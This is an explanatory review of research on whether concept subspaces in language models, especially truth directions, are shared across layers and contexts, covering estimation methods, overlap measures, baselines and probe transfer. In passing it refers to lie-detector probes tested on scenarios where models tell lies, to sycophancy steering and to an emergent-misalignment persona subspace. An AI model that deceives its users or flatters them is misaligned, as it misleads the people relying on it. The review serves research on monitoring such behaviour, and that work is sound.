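# Evidence on whether multi-dimensional concept subspaces are shared across layers and contexts in language models

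## What a concept subspace is and what it means for one to be shared

While a large language model processes text, it holds its intermediate results as long lists of numbers. Many human concepts, such as whether a statement is true, whether a review is positive, or whether a request calls for a refusal, correspond to simple geometric features of those lists. Sometimes a single direction in the space of possible lists captures most of a concept. When a concept needs several directions, their span is its *concept subspace*.

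Whether a concept keeps the same subspace across kinds of text, tasks and stages of the computation is an empirical question. Much practical work assumes that it does. Anyone who trains a detector of false statements on trivia and then runs it on legal advice assumes this, as does anyone whose safety filter deletes one fixed "unsafe" subspace from every prompt. *Keep It CALM* (Park, Lee and Shim, 2026) examined such filtering in the text encoders of image generators and found it unreliable. The evidence is hard to interpret without knowing how each study defines "the same" and what it compares its numbers with.

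### Activations, directions, subspaces and cones

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 32 layers and keeps one vector of 4,096 numbers for each token. Each layer adds its output to that vector instead of replacing it, and this running total is the *residual stream*. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines the residual stream at a given layer as the token's input embedding (the vector with which the token enters the model) plus the outputs of all the attention and feed-forward blocks so far. Attention blocks carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and feed-forward blocks transform each token's vector separately. The values in the residual stream are the *activations*.

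Researchers have to choose which layer and token position to measure. Many studies use the last token of a text, where attention can draw on all the earlier tokens. Each layer adds its output to the same vector, so all layers share one coordinate system. This makes it possible to check whether a direction at layer 10 reappears at layer 20, though the architecture doesn't guarantee that it will.

A *concept direction* is a single vector along which a concept varies. The standard example is gender, in which "king" differs from "queen" and "man" from "woman". Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, count the concept as linearly represented if the difference vectors for all such pairs point the same way, whatever their lengths.

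For example, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) extracted "persona" subspaces with several dimensions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model processed the same response twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected only who was supposed to be speaking. For each subject area, four directions in the 5,120-dimensional activation space summarised these differences, so each subspace had a *rank*, or number of dimensions, of four.

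A *concept cone* is the part of a subspace made up of combinations of some basis directions with non-negative weights. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever we add a, b or any positive mixture of the two to its activations, where a and b are perpendicular directions. These mixtures fill a quarter of the plane spanned by a and b. The vector a − b lies in the plane but outside the cone, and adding it need not produce a refusal. A measure that compares only spans cannot distinguish two cones that span the same plane, even if they point in opposite directions.

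### How researchers estimate a subspace

The simplest estimate of a concept's direction is the *difference in means*, the average activation over examples that have the concept minus the average over examples that lack it. A *logistic probe* is a linear classifier fitted to the same labelled activations, and its weight vector gives the direction. The two directions usually differ because the classifier gives less weight to coordinates in which examples of the same class vary widely. Suppose two classes differ by one unit in each of two coordinates, and the variance within each class is 1 in the first coordinate and 100 in the second. The difference in means points along (1, 1). The best linear separator, which multiplies that difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance, points along (1, 0.01), about 44 degrees away.

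For concepts of higher rank, researchers often build matched pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, subtract the activations pair by pair, and take the leading *principal components* of the differences, the directions along which they vary most. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, do this for refusal and sycophancy with rank two. They subtract the average difference first, so their components describe how the pairs scatter around the average, and the difference in means may lie largely outside the resulting subspace. "The subspace of paired differences" can therefore refer to different subspaces in different papers, depending on whether the average was subtracted.

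*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) finds a concept's subspace by *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, removes the part of every activation that lies along the classifier's weight vector, trains another classifier on what remains, and repeats until no classifier beats guessing. The weight vectors are mutually orthogonal and together span the subspace. On word embeddings, INLP took 35 rounds to reduce a gender classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%, and the paper concludes that dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions span the gender subspace.

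*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which uses the model's behaviour instead of labels to find a subspace. DAS rotates the activations into a new coordinate system, overwrites a few of the new coordinates with the values they take on a different input, rotates back, and runs the rest of the model. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation until the swap changes the output as a stated hypothesis predicts. A version in *RAVEL* (2024) needs less compute because it learns only the k orthogonal vectors that define the swapped subspace instead of the full rotation.

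A concept subspace's rank is partly the researcher's choice, since it depends on how many components they keep, when INLP stops, or what k they give DAS.

The methods also optimise different things, which affects their results. Sadeghi and Becker built a continuous family of directions from the covariance-adjusted discriminant to the difference in means. They measured how well each direction detected a concept and how strongly adding it changed the model's behaviour, holding the disturbance to unrelated text fixed so that no direction could score higher just by disturbing the model more. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for changing behaviour was either the same as the best direction for detection or closer to the difference in means. So "the truth direction" can refer to two different vectors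 even within one layer and one context. A comparison across layers or contexts has to hold the estimation method fixed, or some of the difference it finds will come from the method.

### Three meanings of "shared"

Researchers who write that two contexts share a subspace may have any of three findings in mind.

- *Readout transfer*: a probe trained at one layer or in one context still works at another.
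- *Geometric overlap*: two subspaces, estimated separately, span nearly the same directions.
- *Causal transfer*: changing activations along directions found in one place changes behaviour in the same way elsewhere.

These can differ completely, even in a model whose activations have just two coordinates, x and y. In this example, the two contexts are trivia and news, each with true and false statements, and a researcher estimates a one-dimensional truth subspace separately in each.

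Suppose that true statements raise both x and y in both contexts, but y is noisy in trivia and x is noisy in news. The trivia probe then uses x and the news probe uses y, so their directions are perpendicular. The trivia probe still separates true news statements from false ones, though less cleanly than the news probe does, because x also rises with truth in news. If the later layers depend only on y when they process news, pushing news activations along x doesn't change any answers, so only the readout transfers.

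If truth instead raises x in trivia and lowers it in news, while y stays constant, both estimates return the x-axis and overlap perfectly, but the trivia probe ranks every news item backwards. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random true statement above a random false one, is near 0, where guessing would give 0.5. If the later layers don't use x when they process news, an intervention along x has no effect on news either. According to a proposition in *How are linear representations learned?* (2026), which covers the readout half of this example, a shape probe trained on red objects transfers to blue ones exactly as far as the shape directions in the two colours align, and it points the wrong way if they are opposite.

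Causal transfer can also occur when the directions differ and probes don't transfer. Suppose a statement's truth changes only coordinate x of the activation in trivia and only coordinate y in news, and the later layers answer "true" whenever x + y is large. The two truth directions are perpendicular, and a probe trained on trivia is at chance on news because x never varies there. Adding to x still pushes the model towards "true" in both contexts.

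Trained models show milder versions of these splits. *Readout* can hold without overlap whenever a concept has many usable directions, and the 35 rounds of INLP suggest that this is common. Conversely, *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that two nearly perpendicular probes do not rule out a common subspace of higher rank, since many different weight vectors can read out the same concept. It therefore extracted ten orthogonal predictive directions per concept, compared the two concepts' sets, and found no closely aligned pair.

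Geometric similarity only weakly predicts behavioural effects. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports 1,176 measurements, in four models, of how a steering vector for one behaviour affects another behaviour. The signed cosine between the two behaviours' vectors had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the signed effect. The correlation between their absolute values was only 0.04, so the cosine weakly predicted the direction of the effect and almost nothing about its size. Sharma and colleagues likewise found that some pairs of refusal categories overlapped heavily but had weak effects on one another, while others overlapped little but had strong effects.

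Partial causal transfer is also common. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) estimated directions that govern whether a model answers from the prompt or from what it learned in training, using one task about colours and another about materials. Each task's directions had some effect on the other task, but substantially less than the other task's own directions.

### Measuring the angle between subspaces

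The usual measure of how closely two single directions align is *cosine similarity*, the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

Comparing subspaces of higher rank requires several angles, called *principal angles*. The first is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between unit vectors perpendicular to those already chosen, and there are as many angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions. If the columns of matrices U and V are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, the singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of the principal angles, regardless of which orthonormal bases one picks (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026, *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via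 the Projection Kernel*).

*Projector overlap* is the mean of the squared cosines of the angles. It equals the trace of PQ divided by the rank k, where P = UUᵀ and Q = VVᵀ are the matrices that project onto the two subspaces. It is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for fully perpendicular ones.

The plane spanned by the coordinate axes e₁ and e₂ shares exactly one line with the plane spanned by e₁ and e₃. For these two planes, UᵀV has a 1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Its singular values are 1 and 0, so the principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees, and the overlap is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

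Two random planes in a 4,096-dimensional space overlap far less. A random k-dimensional projector in d dimensions is on average k/d times the identity matrix, because all directions are equally likely. The expected trace of PQ is therefore k²/d, and dividing by k gives a chance level of k/d. For k = 2 and d = 4096, that is about 0.0005, so the overlap of the planes with one line in common is roughly a thousand times chance.

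The overlap alone doesn't show how two subspaces are aligned. An overlap of 0.5 also results when both principal angles are 45 degrees, in which case the planes have no line in common. Nadaf's persona subspaces for four unrelated subject areas, including computer code and sport, are of this second type, with an overlap of 0.513 and angles of roughly 45 degrees between them. The problem grows at higher ranks, where there are more angles, and papers differ in how they summarise them.

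They also differ in normalisation. For subspaces of unequal rank, Sharma and colleagues divide by the smaller rank, so a line lying inside a four-dimensional subspace scores 1. *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (Fang, Tzou and colleagues, 2026) divides by the square root of the product of the ranks, which would give the same line 0.5. Others average the cosines without squaring them, as *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) does for DAS subspaces of rank 16. Two planes with both angles at 60 degrees score 0.5 by that convention and 0.25 as projector overlap. Scores from different papers can be compared only after checking which formula each paper uses.

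### What to compare an overlap with

An overlap of 0.3 can be strong evidence of sharing or no evidence, depending on the overlap expected when nothing is shared. Researchers call that expected value the *null* and obtain it in several ways.

Random subspaces are the easiest null to compute. Low-rank random subspaces are almost perpendicular in wide models. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) measured a mean principal angle of about 88.7 degrees between random low-rank pairs in a residual stream of about 4,000 dimensions. The overlap expected by chance rises with k/d, the ratio of rank to model width. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared groups of directions that the same method had learned from different random starts. In GPT-2, where the group had rank 455, the overlap was 0.683 against a null of 0.592. In Pythia-6.9B,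 where it had rank 114, the overlap was 0.274 against a null of 0.029, a much stronger result despite the smaller overlap.

Random subspaces are a poor baseline for overlap because they spread over all d dimensions, while activations do not. Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems*, found that 30 principal components carried 40–90% of the variance of the residual stream in six models with around 5,000 dimensions. Almost any direction estimated from activations will be tilted toward those few dozen components, whatever the concept, so the subspaces of two unrelated concepts will overlap far more than two random subspaces.

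The size of the effect depends on the *participation ratio*, a standard estimate of how many dimensions the activations effectively use, which takes the place of d in the chance level. It equals the square of the sum of the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance, divided by the sum of their squares. For two vectors drawn independently from a distribution with that covariance, the expected squared dot product divided by the product of the expected squared lengths is the inverse of the participation ratio. If activations used 30 dimensions evenly, two unrelated planes would overlap at about 2/30, or 0.07, more than a hundred times the 0.0005 above.

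Activations at some token positions occupy even fewer effective dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, measured participation ratios of about 9 to 15 in four models at the token just before the answer, where the decision to refuse takes shape, against 27 to 97 at the tokens of the request. In three of the models, 5% of pairs of random directions drawn to match the covariance at the decision token had an absolute cosine of at least 0.41 to 0.51, depending on the model. A cosine of 0.4 would look far above chance if compared with ordinary random vectors, whose cosines in 4,096 dimensions have a standard deviation of about 0.016.

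A null matched to the covariance can also fail. In Qwen2.5-7B, one coordinate held 59% of the residual variance, so nearly all covariance-matched directions pointed along it. The 95th percentile of their projections onto a three-dimensional moral subspace was 0.92, so a real effect could hardly exceed the null. To fix this, Reblitz-Richardson first rescales every coordinate by its standard deviation. Other studies include the covariance in the cosine calculation.

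How much activations vary along a direction is also a poor guide to how much the model uses that direction. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, found that two directions carried 90% of the variance in the last layer of GPT-2 small. Pushing activations there along the eight highest-variance directions moved the output distribution by 0.12 nats (a unit of divergence between probability distributions), while pushes of the same size in random directions moved it by 0.56 nats. If two concept subspaces overlap only because both lie partly along such high-variance directions, what they share may have little effect on the model's behaviour.

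*Shuffled labels* keep the real activations and estimation method and scramble only which examples belong to which class. This works well as a null for readout. When Lee and Vijayan shuffled the answers in a regression, the variance it explained dropped from 65–99% to 2% or less. It works less well for directions, as Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) showed in *SteerCheck* for a direction that steers Qwen3-14B against sycophancy. They estimated the direction as a mean difference over 128 pairs of prompts and compared it with three families of 320 substitutes each, matched on how much they disturbed unrelated text.

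| Substitute directions | Spread (standard deviation) of cosine with the real direction | Share with cosine of 0.5 or more | Draws whose effect exceeded the real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random in the whole space | 0.014 | 0% | 0 of 320 |
| Random within the top eight principal components | 0.34 | 7.8% | 0 of 320 |
| Real pairs with randomly flipped signs | 0.58 | 25.3% | 4 of 320 |

Flipping signs was meant to remove the concept but only partly did so. If each pair's difference already points largely along the concept direction, a sum with random signs still contains a random multiple of that direction, and rescaling the sum to unit length restores that component's size. Luo and colleagues show that the spread of the cosine between the substitute and real directions is roughly the typical fraction of a pair's difference that lies along the average difference, and that adding pairs does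 not shrink it. All four substitutes that beat the real direction had cosines above 0.80 with it. Real sharing can therefore fail to beat this kind of null, so such a failure is weak evidence against sharing.

A *control concept* goes through the same pipeline as the concept of interest but should not show the effect under study. Nadaf's persona subspaces overlapped at 0.513, which is 657 times the random null of 0.00078, but writing-style subspaces built in the same way from the same subject areas overlapped more, at 0.801. Formal and casual prose differ in much the same way whether the subject is medicine or code, so any contrast that ignores subject matter will score high. The persona result therefore needed a test of whether persona was merely style under another name, and the two shared cores overlapped at only 0.182. This is one model and one author, but comparing persona only with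 the random null would have been misleading.

Researchers can also use controls as low and high reference points for shared structure. Park and colleagues compared seven categories of unsafe content with unrelated harmless categories, which should share no structure, and with groups of dog breeds, which should share a lot. The unsafe categories resembled the unrelated ones.

The *reliability ceiling* guards against the opposite mistake, treating a low overlap as a real difference. Two estimates of the same direction from separate samples never agree perfectly, and small errors add up over thousands of dimensions. If the true difference in means has length 1 and each half of the data gives an estimate with an error of 0.01 in each of 4,096 coordinates, the total error in each estimate has length 0.64, and the cosine between the two estimates is about 1/(1 + 0.41), or 0.71. In that case, a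 cosine of 0.7 between two contexts is about what we would expect if their directions were identical.

The usual procedure is to split the data in half, estimate the direction in each half and record the cosine between the two estimates. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) split patients this way to judge the similarity of two error directions against what the sample size allowed. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) split 100 pairs of sentiment messages by topic, so that messages on the same topic would not inflate the agreement, and averaged over 100 random partitions. Agreement depends heavily on sample size. When Park and colleagues estimated a category's subspace from two disjoint sets of terms, the angles between the estimates were large with five terms in each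 set and shrank with ten and twenty. Agreement between halves also understates the reliability of the full sample, since each half has only half the data. In the example above, two independent estimates from full-size samples would have a cosine of about 0.83.

If two contexts have different reliabilities, the ceiling for a comparison between them is the square root of the product of those reliabilities. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) applies this to correlations between models, where measures with reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.90 cannot correlate above 0.85. The same formula holds for the cosine of two mean differences with independent errors. Dividing an observed value by its ceiling corrects for the noise, but a low ceiling also magnifies any remaining error. A corrected value above 1 means the assumptions behind the correction have failed.

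## Testing truth probes on new statement types and at every layer

Researchers have run more transfer tests on truth than on most concepts, and the simplest is to insert the word "not". A probe that detects truth should score "Paris is not in Australia" as high as "Paris is in France". The best-known early probes failed this test, and attempts to explain the failure led to the claim that models represent truth in a two-dimensional subspace instead of along a single direction. Later work checked whether that subspace is the same at every layer.

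### Probes that reverse on the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt a lie detector by Azaria and Mitchell. The detector is a small neural network that takes one token's activation and returns the probability that the statement is true. They trained it on activations from LLaMA-30B, Meta's 60-layer model, using statements about subjects such as animals, inventions and chemical elements, and always tested it on a subject left out of training. Its accuracy on affirmative scientific facts was 81–83%, depending on the layer. On claims about companies, it was 74–77% at two layers and 72% at the last layer.

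They then negated the test statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to 37–41% on facts and 43–56% on companies. Since about half the statements were true, guessing would have given 50%. Five of the six results were below that, so these probes still captured some information but gave part of it the wrong sign.

More varied training data helped only a little. Levinstein and Herrmann retrained the probes with 550 negated company statements and the affirmative versions of the facts under test, and accuracy on negated facts rose to 53–60%. They concluded that the probes had probably found a feature that correlates with truth in the training data, not truth itself. The result is limited because they examined only the last layer and layers 52 and 56, and the 550 negations made up about 3% of the more than 16,000 training statements.

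In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) chose where to probe more carefully, by *patching* activations in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They ran the model on a prompt ending in a true statement ("The city of Toronto is in Canada") and copied its activation at one token and one layer into a run on the matching false statement ("The city of Chicago is in Canada"). If this shifted the model's answer towards "TRUE", that activation affected the answer. The activations that mattered were at the city's name, at the statement's last word and full stop, and at the place where the model gives its answer. They therefore probed the 13B model at the full stop in layer 15.

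There, linear probes transferred well. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") scored above 95% on statements about the meaning of Spanish words in the two larger models, although the two sets differ in subject and wording. Training on city statements together with their negations improved accuracy on other datasets, with most of the gain coming from negated Spanish statements.

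Marks and Tegmark also trained control probes for the plausibility of a text, using non-factual passages that ended in either the model's most likely next word or its hundredth most likely. These probes did well on plain Spanish translations, where truth and the model's probability for the text correlate at 0.95. They did worse than chance on some other sets, especially those where true statements are less probable than false ones. For negated translations the correlation is −0.89, because a model predicts, for example, "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". Plausibility alone therefore cannot explain why the truth probes transfer.

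The geometry varies with depth and model size. In the 13B model's early layers, true and false city statements separate along one direction and their negations along the opposite direction. Around layer 12 the two directions are roughly perpendicular, and in later layers they align. "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements separate in opposite directions at 13B and in the same direction at 70B. Marks and Tegmark based this on plots of the leading principal components and reported no angles or null comparison, so the pattern needed follow-up measurement.

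### From a line to a plane

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, a paper at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, turned the pattern into an explicit model. The activation at the end of a statement is

a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is the mean activation for statements on that subject, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is the *general truth direction*, along which true statements lie on the same side whatever their wording. The vector t_P is the *polarity-sensitive truth direction*, along which true and false swap sides when the statement contains a negation.

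Substituting p into the formula gives the two observed directions. For affirmative statements, p = +1 and a = μ + τ(t_G + t_P), so true and false statements separate along t_A = t_G + t_P. For negated statements, p = −1 and a = μ + τ(t_G − t_P), so they separate along t_N = t_G − t_P. Both directions lie in the two-dimensional concept subspace spanned by t_G and t_P.

The model also gives the condition under which an affirmative probe transfers. If the probe scores activations along t_A, the gap it finds between true and false negated statements is proportional to

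t_A · t_N = (t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

The probe ranks negated statements correctly when t_G is longer than t_P, no better than chance when the two are equally long, and backwards when t_P is longer. The three stages that Marks and Tegmark saw in their plots (opposite, perpendicular, aligned) then correspond to a single quantity going from negative through zero to positive.

The same algebra suggests why Levinstein and Herrmann's extra training data helped so little. If a share q of the training statements is affirmative and truth is balanced within each group, the difference in means points along t_G + (2q − 1) t_P. An even split of affirmative and negated statements gives t_G alone. With 3% negations, the direction is about t_G + 0.9 t_P, close to the t_G + t_P that results from no negations. Their probes were neural networks, so the formula fits them only loosely, but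 Marks and Tegmark's gain from a half-negated training set is consistent with this explanation.

The meaning of t_P is less settled than its name suggests. The product τp is +1 for "Paris is in France" and for the false "Paris is not in France", and −1 when Australia replaces France in either statement, so it depends only on whether the two names belong together. Marks and Tegmark had proposed such a feature, which they called "close association". If they are right, t_P doesn't need to combine truth with negation, because a model could compute the association as soon as it has processed both names and apply the "not" later.

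Bürger and colleagues learned the directions from simple affirmative and negated statements on a limited number of topics, all ending in a full stop. They found the plane in LLaMA3-8B (both the base and the chat version), LLaMA2-13B-chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. They also built a classifier, TTPD, on the plane. Its published figures are 94% or 95% on simple statements, but they differ by more than a point on 52 role-play scenarios in which the model itself tells a lie.

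| Where the figure appears | Accuracy on the model's own lies |
|---|---|
| Abstract on the conference site | 82% |
| Abstract of the published paper | 94% |
| Conference talk | 93.8 ± 1.5% |
| Bürger's summary on the forum LessWrong | 95 ± 2% |

The 82% probably comes from an earlier version of the classifier, since Bürger and colleagues give about 94% in the published abstract and repeated that figure in the talk. On 52 scenarios, the difference between 82% and 95% is about seven cases. *Truth is Universal* also gives baselines on the same scenarios, 79 ± 8% for logistic regression and 73 ± 12% for an unsupervised probe. The ranges for TTPD and logistic regression nearly touch. All of these results concern t_G, so high accuracy on lies shows that one direction in the plane transfers, but it is not evidence about whether the plane is the same at other layers.

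Marks and Tegmark tested causal transfer, but their experiments predate this account and used test statements that cannot separate the two directions. They took directions from one dataset, added them to the activations of false statements about Spanish words (or subtracted them from true ones), and measured how much the model's answer changed. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true statements. In the 13B model, the difference-in-means direction from city statements scored 0.77 and the logistic direction 0.13, although the two probes were about equally accurate. Including negated city statements raised the difference-in-means score to 0.85.

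However, the direction found from plausible versus implausible text, which contains no facts, scored 0.70. In the 70B model it scored 0.68, above the city direction's 0.58, though it was much weaker at turning true statements false (0.27 versus 0.89). All the test statements were affirmative, so truth and plausibility coincided, and a push along either t_G or t_P would help. Negated test statements would have separated truth from plausibility. The experiment shows causal transfer, since a direction found on cities changes verdicts on Spanish vocabulary, but it only partly shows that the direction transferred because it represents truth.

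### The plane in a small model

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, posted in July 2026 by the independent researcher Francesco Karim Vicidomini, is a more recent test that measures the reversal. It covers 14 small models, and its polarity experiment uses Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each fact appears in four forms (affirmative or negated, true or false), and all four forms of each test fact were held out of training. At layer 14 of 28, the affirmative axis had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, an almost complete reversal. The general direction t_G reached 0.954 on the negated statements. The cosine between t_A and t_N was −0.415.

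That cosine fixes the relative size of the two components. If t_A and t_N have equal length, t_G and t_P are perpendicular, and with r = |t_P|/|t_G|

cos(t_A, t_N) = (1 − r²)/(1 + r²)

Setting this to −0.415 gives r² = 1.415/0.585 = 2.42 and r = 1.56, so the polarity-sensitive part is about one and a half times as long as the general part. In units where t_G has length 1, the four kinds of statement sit at these points:

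| Statement | Position along t_G | Position along t_P | Score along t_A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | +1 | +1.56 | +3.4 |
| Paris is in Australia (false) | −1 | −1.56 | −3.4 |
| Paris is not in Australia (true) | +1 | −1.56 | −1.4 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | +1.56 | +1.4 |

At this ratio, a difference in means still ranks negations backwards if more than about 71% of its training statements are affirmative.

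Vicidomini also recovered the polarity direction without labelling any statement as negated. The method takes true/false pairs of both polarities, subtracts the activations within each pair, and finds the dominant direction in the differences. At layer 15, this direction had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and 0.157 with t_G. Someone who used this common method on mixed data to find "the truth direction" would instead get the direction that changes sign under negation as the first component.

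The best of 29 candidate layers can look good by luck, so Vicidomini's null repeats the search. Vicidomini randomly swapped the true and false labels within pairs, reran everything including the choice of layer, and recorded the best AUROC. Over 200 repetitions the null averaged 0.588, with a 95th percentile of 0.664, against 0.938 for the real labels on 45 well-known facts. This tests the readout but not the direction itself, because swapping the two members of a pair only flips the sign of their difference, and the dominant direction of a set of differences is the same whatever their signs. The null also covers the affirmative axis but not the −0.415, which comes from one small model, at a layer that Vicidomini chose by performance on affirmative statements. That choice favours layers where t_G + t_P is strong, regardless of which term makes the sum strong.

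Whether a statement ends in a full stop affects what a truth probe measures. With a final full stop, the probe reads the same token in the true and false versions, so any difference in its activation must come from earlier tokens. Without it, the last token is the answer word itself, so the probe also picks up the difference between words such as "star" and "planet". Across six models, dropping the full stop raised the average AUROC at layer 0, before any computation, from 0.500 to 0.534. It also shrank the gap between a full linear probe and the single axis from 0.094 to 0.016. Truth then looked one-dimensional in every model, but only because word differences had affected the measurement. Marks and Tegmark had the same problem when they read the last word instead of the full stop, and sometimes found clusters for statements ending in "China". Estimates of how many dimensions truth takes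 up are therefore comparable only between studies that read the same kind of token.

### The same plane at different depths

The best layer for reading truth also varies across Vicidomini's 14 models, from about a third of the way through the network (layer 10 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B) to nearly two thirds (layer 20 of 32 in a Granite model). Bürger and colleagues analysed a single layer, which was layer 12 for LLaMA3-8B. They used the standard rule of choosing the layer with the highest ratio of variance between the true and false classes to variance within them. Within a set of affirmative statements, separation along t_P counts towards that ratio as much as separation along t_G.

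In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a logistic probe on the final token at every layer and tested each probe on other tasks at the same layer. They mainly used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and repeated the work on a smaller Llama and two Gemma models.

A probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" classifies them almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated city statements, the same probe has an AUROC near 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, but it transfers well in the middle layers. Accuracy on the training task is nearly the same at layers 6 and 20, so it would not show this difference.

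Poulis and colleagues then measured what fraction of the truth-related variance each of the two directions explains.

| Layer | General direction t_G | Polarity-sensitive direction t_P |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.1 | about 0.38 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| 16 | larger share | shrinking |

If these fractions are proportional to squared lengths, the formula above gives a cosine between t_A and t_N of about −0.6 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12, turning positive after that. Marks and Tegmark had plotted the same sequence for a different model. The two components are equal at layer 12, where a plane with two comparable axes is easiest to see. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the plane reflects a transition in the model's processing and is not a universal property of truth.

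They describe the early probes as capturing sentence polarity, but strictly the probes capture the product τp. Polarity alone cannot separate true statements from false ones, since half the statements of each polarity are true. If τp reflects an association between the two names in a statement, its early dominance makes sense, because a model can associate Paris with France before it has processed how "not" changes the sentence.

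By layer 12, the Llama model no longer shows the value of −0.415 that Vicidomini reports at half depth. Smaller models may separate the two components later, or never fully, which would fit the effect of model size in Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons. Nobody has run the layer-by-layer decomposition across a range of model sizes.

Poulis and colleagues also computed the cosine between probes for the same task at every pair of layers. For simple factual tasks, the early-layer probes point in different directions, but after a sharp change in the middle layers, the late-layer probes are similar to one another. This convergence is weaker for arithmetic and counting tasks. The residual stream produces some of the late agreement, because each layer adds to the vector and whatever later layers don't change carries forward. Some of the early disagreement may be noise. With about 1,100 training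 statements and 4,096 coordinates, many weight vectors fit a logistic probe's training data equally well, and the study doesn't compare probes trained on separate halves of the data at the same layer, which would show how much of the difference is real.

Reading several layers together adds little to the best single one. On the 45 well-known facts, Vicidomini's classifier that read all layers scored 0.923, against 0.938 for the best layer alone, and on harder data the gain was at most 0.019. One block after readability peaks, the feed-forward output starts to push against the truth axis. Removing the component parallel to the axis restored readability in 17 of 18 interventions, while removing a random direction changed nothing. At least part of the decline therefore happens because the model erases the signal along the old direction, not because the truth direction rotates away from the one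 the probe uses.

### Asking the model to judge

The wording around a statement can change the truth direction as much as a negation does. Poulis and colleagues compared activations for a statement on its own and for the same statement placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple factual statements, the two probe directions had low cosine similarity in the early and middle layers and were almost perpendicular overall. For arithmetic and counting, they were more alike in the last layers. Directions under differently worded instructions were highly aligned with each other, so the presence of an instruction matters more than its wording.

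The controls complicate this explanation because the direction shifts most when the prompt combines a question with a cue that an answer comes next. Ending the instructed prompt with a full stop instead of a colon made almost no difference. Keeping the question but dropping the word "Answer" gave directions closely aligned with the bare-statement ones. Replacing the question with a nonsense sentence ("Green table running bright.") while keeping "Answer:" lowered the cosine with the bare-statement direction, but by less than a real question did. At that cue the model is preparing its own reply, so the probe may be detecting the upcoming reply as much as the truth of the statement.

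The shift affects probe accuracy unevenly. Probes trained on bare statements lost accuracy on activations from prompts with instructions, sharply at particular layers for plain and negated city facts and consistently for the counting tasks. Arithmetic probes lost less accuracy. Instructions could also improve transfer. At layer 25, probes trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly to factual statements without an instruction but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with one. The control prompts did not produce that gain, so the request to judge correctness is the likely cause. The gain also depended on the model family, with arithmetic probes improving on facts in the Llama models and counting probes in the Gemma models.

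*How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) finds a milder version of this when the added text is context instead of an instruction. Across four models and four datasets, the truth vectors with and without context were roughly perpendicular in early layers and converged in the middle ones. In later layers, the angle settled in some cases and grew again in others. Context also generally lengthened the vector, so true and false activations moved further apart. The early perpendicularity is unsurprising, because before a model has computed much about truth, both vectors are mostly estimation error, and independent errors are nearly perpendicular.

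In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) report that truth directions transfer well between short conversations that end on a lie but poorly to longer conversations.

### Statements that take computation

Most of the results so far concern facts that a model can look up in one step. The counting and arithmetic tasks of Poulis and colleagues are part of a set of nine that moves beyond one-step lookup in stages. The factual tasks range from single facts, negations and conjunctions to counting claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." The arithmetic tasks contain one, two or three operations. All the city tasks require the same knowledge of which city is in which country, so a failure on a harder task cannot come from a missing fact.

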